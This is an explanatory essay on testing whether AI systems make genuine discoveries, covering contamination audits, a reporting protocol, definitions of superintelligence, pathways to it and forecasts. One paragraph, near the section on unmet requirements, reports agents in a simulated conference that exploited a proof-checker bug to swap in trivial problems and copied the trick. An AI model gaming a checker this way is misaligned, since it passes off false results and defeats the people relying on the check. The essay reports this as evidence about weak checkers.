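Another approach is to test a skill that discovery requires, using material that nobody has published. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the solver into small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal. The solver has to work these out by acting and watching what happens, so unlike a model answering exam questions, it makes its own observations. People can solve all the environments, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

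In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long session. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, but the higher one is better evidence of what OpenAI's whole system can do. Because the scores differ by about 37 points, readers need to know which harness produced a score to interpret it.

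Even a perfect score wouldn't add to human knowledge, since people designed the environments and have solved them. It would show that the system can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by experiment, but a laboratory problem, unlike these environments, may have no solution.

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects that tests like the ARC puzzles reward machines for behaving like people. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a test that his team published in *Nature Communications*. Models have to find the rule behind sequences of abstract data, predict what comes next and produce such sequences themselves.

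It is based on compression, which Shalyt and colleagues also use to judge discoveries. The digits of the square root of 2 look random, but a short program can print any number of them, and anyone who finds that program can predict the next digit. A program that only stores the first thousand digits can't predict any more. Testers can generate new sequences from random programs, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. However, mathematicians have proved that no method can find the shortest program for every sequence, so any practical score is an approximation.

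Zenil's team found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors. He takes this as a sign that developers tune models to do well on human-style tests. This is plausible, but a newer model could also score worse because it gives quick answers to questions that look like simple puzzles. Zenil says that the systems that have recently solved old mathematical problems also use symbolic tools, unlike bare language models. A bare model's low score is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with a proof checker.

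### How leaks change a result

A hypothetical example shows how much an audit can matter. Suppose researchers collect 200 discoveries made after a model's knowledge cutoff. For each one, they describe the state of the field before the discovery and ask the model to pick the real discovery from five options, four of which are plausible but false. It chooses correctly 70 times.

Someone guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, or 40 times on average. To judge whether 70 could be luck, the researchers calculate how many standard deviations it is above that average. With n questions, k right answers and a chance p of guessing each one, this is:

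z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7, so z is 30/5.7, or about 5.3. Guessing would produce a score this high less than once in a million tests.

Auditors then look for early versions of the discoveries, such as conference abstracts or preprints, that the model could have read. They don't know which questions it answered correctly, so that can't bias their search. They find leaks in 30 cases, 24 of which the model got right. Without those cases, it has 46 right out of 170, or 27 per cent. Guessing would get 34 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2, so z falls to about 2.3. Guessing alone would do that well about once in 90 tests.

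The remaining evidence is fragile because the auditors may have missed some leaks. If the model also answered 80 per cent of those correctly, four missed leaks would be enough to bring z below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 20 would account for the model's whole advantage. Auditors who find 80 per cent of leaks would have missed seven or eight.

The 20 per cent baseline could also be too low. People who write false discoveries may make them vaguer than the real ones, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject could often pick the real one. To check, the researchers could give the model the five options without the background. If it were right 26 per cent of the time on the 170 clean questions, it would get about 44 of them from the wording alone, and a score of 46 with the background would not show that it could predict discoveries.

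### A protocol

These tests fail in different ways, most of them avoidable. A researcher or company claiming that a model has gone beyond the public record should do five things.

1. State the baseline before the test. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a deliberately weak conjecture that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. A claim that leaves all those blanks open can hardly turn out to be false. A better one would be that a named system, with $300 and no human help, will prove a statement that no source from before August 2026 proves.

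2. Fix the human comparison. The people should be experts in the subject, with the same search tools and the same amount of time as the model. The weeks that First Proof's contributors spent on their problems are only a rough guide, because they were also working out what to ask. Equal time can still be unequal effort, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the report should give the cost as well.

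3. Log human help. The log should contain every prompt, hint and document that people gave the system, and say who chose which attempts to continue. A person who knows the answer can give much of it away in the question. OpenAI says that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

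4. Count failures. The researchers should list the problems in advance and report every attempt. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of related results. The rest may not all be failures, because the company published only results it considered significant.

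5. Have outsiders check the result, its novelty and the test itself. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, named the difficulty of checking the solutions as a main finding of the second round, according to Harvard FAS. Outsiders may also have ties to the companies. First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it doesn't use them to pay its editors. The checkers should include some worthless answers to see whether the test rejects them. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the researchers tried this on a standard test for simplified models of chaotic systems, which asks whether a model can predict its own future. A model that set every quantity to zero passed for 124 of 129 systems, because a quantity that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

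## What "superintelligence" means and how far current systems are from it

Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to surpass people at nearly every cognitive task, so a system could make many verified discoveries without being superintelligent. The definitions differ in what they measure and whom the system must outperform.

### Beating individuals or organisations

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and Scientific American traces today's talk of imminent superintelligence to that idea.

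The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

- **Speed:** a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year's thinking would take less than an hour.
- **Collective:** many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now.
- **Quality:** a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

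*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least half of them, an "expert" 90 per cent and a "virtuoso" 99 per cent. A system at the top level outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can reach the top level in chess, but only a general system at that level counts as superintelligent. The ranking leaves out physical tasks but includes learning new skills.

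Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly. In virtually every field, it would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in at most a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

They also consider a second definition, which counts a system as superintelligent once a large group of people can't improve its performance. They prefer their first definition, partly because people who use AI to extend their own abilities could keep making the second harder to meet.

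### A measure that doesn't involve people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that makes no comparison with humans:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Here π is the agent (whatever chooses the actions), and Υ is its score. Each μ is an environment, which is a world plus a rule for giving rewards in it. V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

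K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) is larger for simpler environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. Perfect results in one 10-bit environment therefore count as much as perfect results in 1,024 of the 20-bit environments.

Nobody can calculate this score for a person or a machine, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. Finding the shortest program means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones.

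The measure is still useful in theory because mathematicians know what the best possible agent would do. Hutter's AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is also impossible to compute, but approximations to it improve with more computing power, which suggests that intelligence is a continuum and that humans are nowhere near the top. One objection is that doing well on average across all computable worlds may have little to do with being useful in ours.

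| Definition | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | The cleverest person |
| Bostrom, speed | How fast it does what a mind can do | A human mind |
| Bostrom, collective | Joint performance in many fields | Any existing group or system |
| Bostrom, quality | How well it thinks | A human mind |
| Legg and Hutter | Average reward in all computable environments | None |
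| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks people care about | Tens of thousands of experts |

Broad knowledge alone doesn't satisfy any of these. A national library holds more than anyone could learn, but it can't perform tasks. A model that answered like a good graduate student in every subject would know more than any person, but specialists would still outperform it in their own subjects.

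A system can also meet one standard in one field and fail another. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI beat champion debaters by writing more and faster. This is an advantage in speed, and there was no evidence of higher quality. In mathematics, about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a Navier–Stokes proof that no individual had found. But in Kirgis and colleagues' small test of open-ended AI research, agents couldn't write an acceptable conference paper.

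The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours in total. Twenty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 400 million hours. Nobody has organised a human effort of that size on one theorem, so we don't know whether the agents would have outperformed it.

### The claim that superintelligence is already here

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, March 2026), the economist Noah Smith argues that current AI is already superintelligent. Before 2022, computers had superhuman speed and memory but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise many kinds of pattern. Language models now have these abilities at roughly a human level. Combined with a computer's speed and memory, they let AI read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once. Smith admits that AI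 is worse than people at some tasks, but replies that chimpanzees beat people at some memory tasks and nobody concludes that people aren't generally intelligent.

Smith is right that a system can be more powerful than any person without being better at everything. But he requires only that AI can do mental tasks no human can, which is a much weaker standard than the definitions above. Even the closest of those, Bostrom's speed form, requires a system to do everything a human mind can do. Smith lists permanent autonomy and long-term memory among the things AI would need before it could take control of the planet. These gaps are more serious than losing a memory game to a chimpanzee, since people depend on long-term memory in almost every job.

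He also suggests that AI may never become much better than people at judgement. Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but presumably gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch. If people are already near the limit in such matters, no machine can meet Good's definition, which requires far surpassing them at every intellectual activity. Machines could still be much faster than people, or do more as a group.

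After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a stronger argument. He notes that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers. He says the exam's hardest problems take more raw intellect than everyday engineering or business, yet models needed two more years of work before they could do much of that engineering. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says the models lacked context and specialised knowledge, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

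Wang expects this to happen again at a higher level. He considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field. According to Business Today, he concludes that only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" keep AI from beating the best people in every field.

This assumes that mathematics and other work lie on one scale of difficulty, which is roughly true for people but may not be for machines. The assumption also conflicts with the research test by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents handled the routine technical work but failed at deciding what to try and when to change course. Those agents used an older model than the one behind the Riemann proof, so repeating the test with newer models would be a good check on Wang's view. Even if he is right, "know-how" and "experimentation" cover the skills that people can't write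 down and every fact that nobody has observed yet. These could take much longer to acquire than the mathematics did.

### The sceptics' reply

Elon Musk also said that the proof showed superintelligence had arrived. On November 22, Yann LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but cars still can't drive themselves everywhere a person can, even though developers have billions of hours of training data. Robots also can't match an eight-year-old at tasks the child has never practised.

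Other users replied that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The second reply shrinks the gap in LeCun's comparison, but the gap is still large. A billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours of lessons and 10,000 times as long as a 17-year-old's entire waking life, which is about 100,000 hours. So the comparison still suggests that people learn from far less data, though it is less relevant to definitions such as Morris and colleagues', which exclude physical tasks.

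Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that a system with human-level general intelligence wouldn't have needed Alpöge to guide it. He also points to the help Claude had from Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was impressive but led to little outside chess.

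The comparison with Deep Blue seems too strong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and conducts searches. Marcus's point about guidance is better, because every definition above concerns what a machine can do, and a mathematician and a machine produced the proof together. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published in October, Marcus was more open-minded about OpenAI's hundreds of results. He wrote that they could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean that wouldn't work elsewhere, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

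Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a far more alarming conclusion from a similar premise. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He and Marcus agree that these methods work best where results can be checked, but disagree about how much of the world that covers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a possible future in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

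### What current systems have not been able to show

A superintelligent system would keep learning from its own work. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights once training ends. The model can still pick up new rules during a session, as GPT-6 Astra does in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and it can save notes for later. But notes contain only what someone thought to write down. If developers keep updating the weights instead, new training can degrade what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A version of Genewein and colleagues' report that covers events of autumn 2026 still lists continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models.

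A superintelligence would also choose worthwhile questions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded on November 27 that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean. The same article mentions a 16-year-old who was solving combinatorics conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop. As answers become that easy to get, choosing the question becomes a larger part of the work. The current division of labour doesn't show that models can't choose good questions, because companies have mostly given them famous problems that everyone already considers important. This ability is also slow to test, since a good research programme may take years to prove its worth.

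A third requirement is to work well without a ready-made checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents exposed this, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Agents can therefore exploit a faulty checker even in mathematics, and most checkers in other fields are worse. The boycott is mildly encouraging because it suggests that AI systems could do some of the checking.

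Finally, a superintelligence would have to be reliable across fields. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an AI agent that finds suppliers, compares them, asks about changes to a product, negotiates, pays and verifies delivery. As in the 50-step calculation described earlier, small risks of failure build up. If each of the six steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to 26 per cent. To complete a 1,000-step job nine times in ten, an agent could fail only about once in every 9,500 steps.

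Ding and Wang blame the environment more than the agent, because websites built for people shuffle their search results and list goods that have sold out. They want commercial supply platforms with more predictable responses. They work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Their calculation also leaves out retries. An agent that noticed every failure and retried the step once would succeed at 99 per cent of steps and 94 per cent of six-step jobs. But this requires a way to detect failures, so weak checking also makes long jobs less reliable.

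### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could get from roughly human level to superintelligence. Developers can pursue several at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

The first is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit of computing. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. But developers may run out of good human text later this decade, though simulations and a model's own checked work could replace some of it. Money, energy and chip production may also not grow fast enough, and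 chips can spend more time moving data than calculating.

New methods are another pathway. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the present recipe won't reach even human-level AGI without additions such as continual learning. Getting there may require a completely different design, and nobody can forecast when someone will find one. Research also gets harder as a field matures. By one estimate, keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI systems that do research could offset this. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Systems trained on human concepts may also be unable to form new ones, a possibility called the abstraction barrier.

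Superintelligence could also come from groups of AI systems, even if no single system gets far past human level. Developers can copy a trained specialist as often as they like, and the copies can share what they learn far faster than people can talk. An AI chief executive, for example, could hold a conversation with every employee. But larger groups need more coordination, and false beliefs can spread through them. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may add much less than a thousand different people would. Researchers don't yet know which tasks such groups do well.

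The last pathway is Good's, in which AI improves AI. AI can write better code, design better chips, produce better training data, or divide work among specialists and use the savings to add more of them. The effect depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose AI's abilities double in 12 months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years, which is where the mathematical idea of a "singularity" comes from. If the doublings took 12, 18 and 27 months, progress would slow even though AI was still improving AI. In either case, building chip factories takes time. Genewein and colleagues think a lack of good tests for superhuman ability could also stall the process.

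Governments or companies could also deliberately slow progress on all four pathways. Within days of the Riemann announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times. Competition between companies and countries makes such a cap harder to achieve.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some problems appear to need exponentially more computing as they get larger. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the computing power raises the largest solvable n by only one. Multiplying it by ten billion raises n by 33. A superintelligence therefore couldn't play provably perfect chess by searching every possible game.

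This limit matters less than it seems to, because an approximate answer is often good enough. Chess programs beat every human player while searching only a tiny part of the game. Mathematicians also haven't proved that most of the problems they consider hard really are hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If one of these is correct, some problems are easier than computer scientists assumed.

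Physical experiments impose a firmer limit. If developing a drug takes one year of thinking and five years of trials, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster cuts the total from six years to just over five. It could shorten this further only with fewer or shorter trials. On a task like this, no system could easily meet Genewein and colleagues' requirement of working ten times faster than experts.

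Missing measurements and chaos limit prediction for every forecaster, however intelligent. Logic sets limits too. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. We can't infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or build a working fusion plant. That depends on how good the approximations and experiments turn out to be, and people may have to try them to find out.

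### When forecasters expect it

Published forecasts are mostly about AGI, and their definitions vary widely:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

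Metaculus's weaker question requires several abilities, including holding a convincing conversation and playing an old video game. The stronger one also requires passing a demanding Turing test and assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree by then that AGI had arrived.

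According to NDTV, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that it might take "a few thousand days", according to Scientific American, which would mean roughly 2030 to 2032 if "a few" is two or three. Both estimates are earlier than the institute's dates for AGI, so different definitions can't explain the whole disagreement.

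The rest of the disagreement about dates comes largely from how much weight people give to recent trends. AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that length doubles every four months, it would take a little over two years to reach tasks that take a person a working year. If the length doubles every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would take four years. Someone who expects the trend to stop, or who thinks performance on tidy software tasks is a poor guide to other work, will choose a much later date.

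Genewein and colleagues' threshold is much further away, even if the fast trend continues. Getting from a working year to 400 million hours would take almost 18 more doublings, or about six more years at four months each. This calculation is crude because a large organisation's work isn't one long task and nobody has measured a trend anywhere near that scale. But it suggests how two people who agree about the pace of progress could give dates for "superintelligence" that are years apart if they define it differently.
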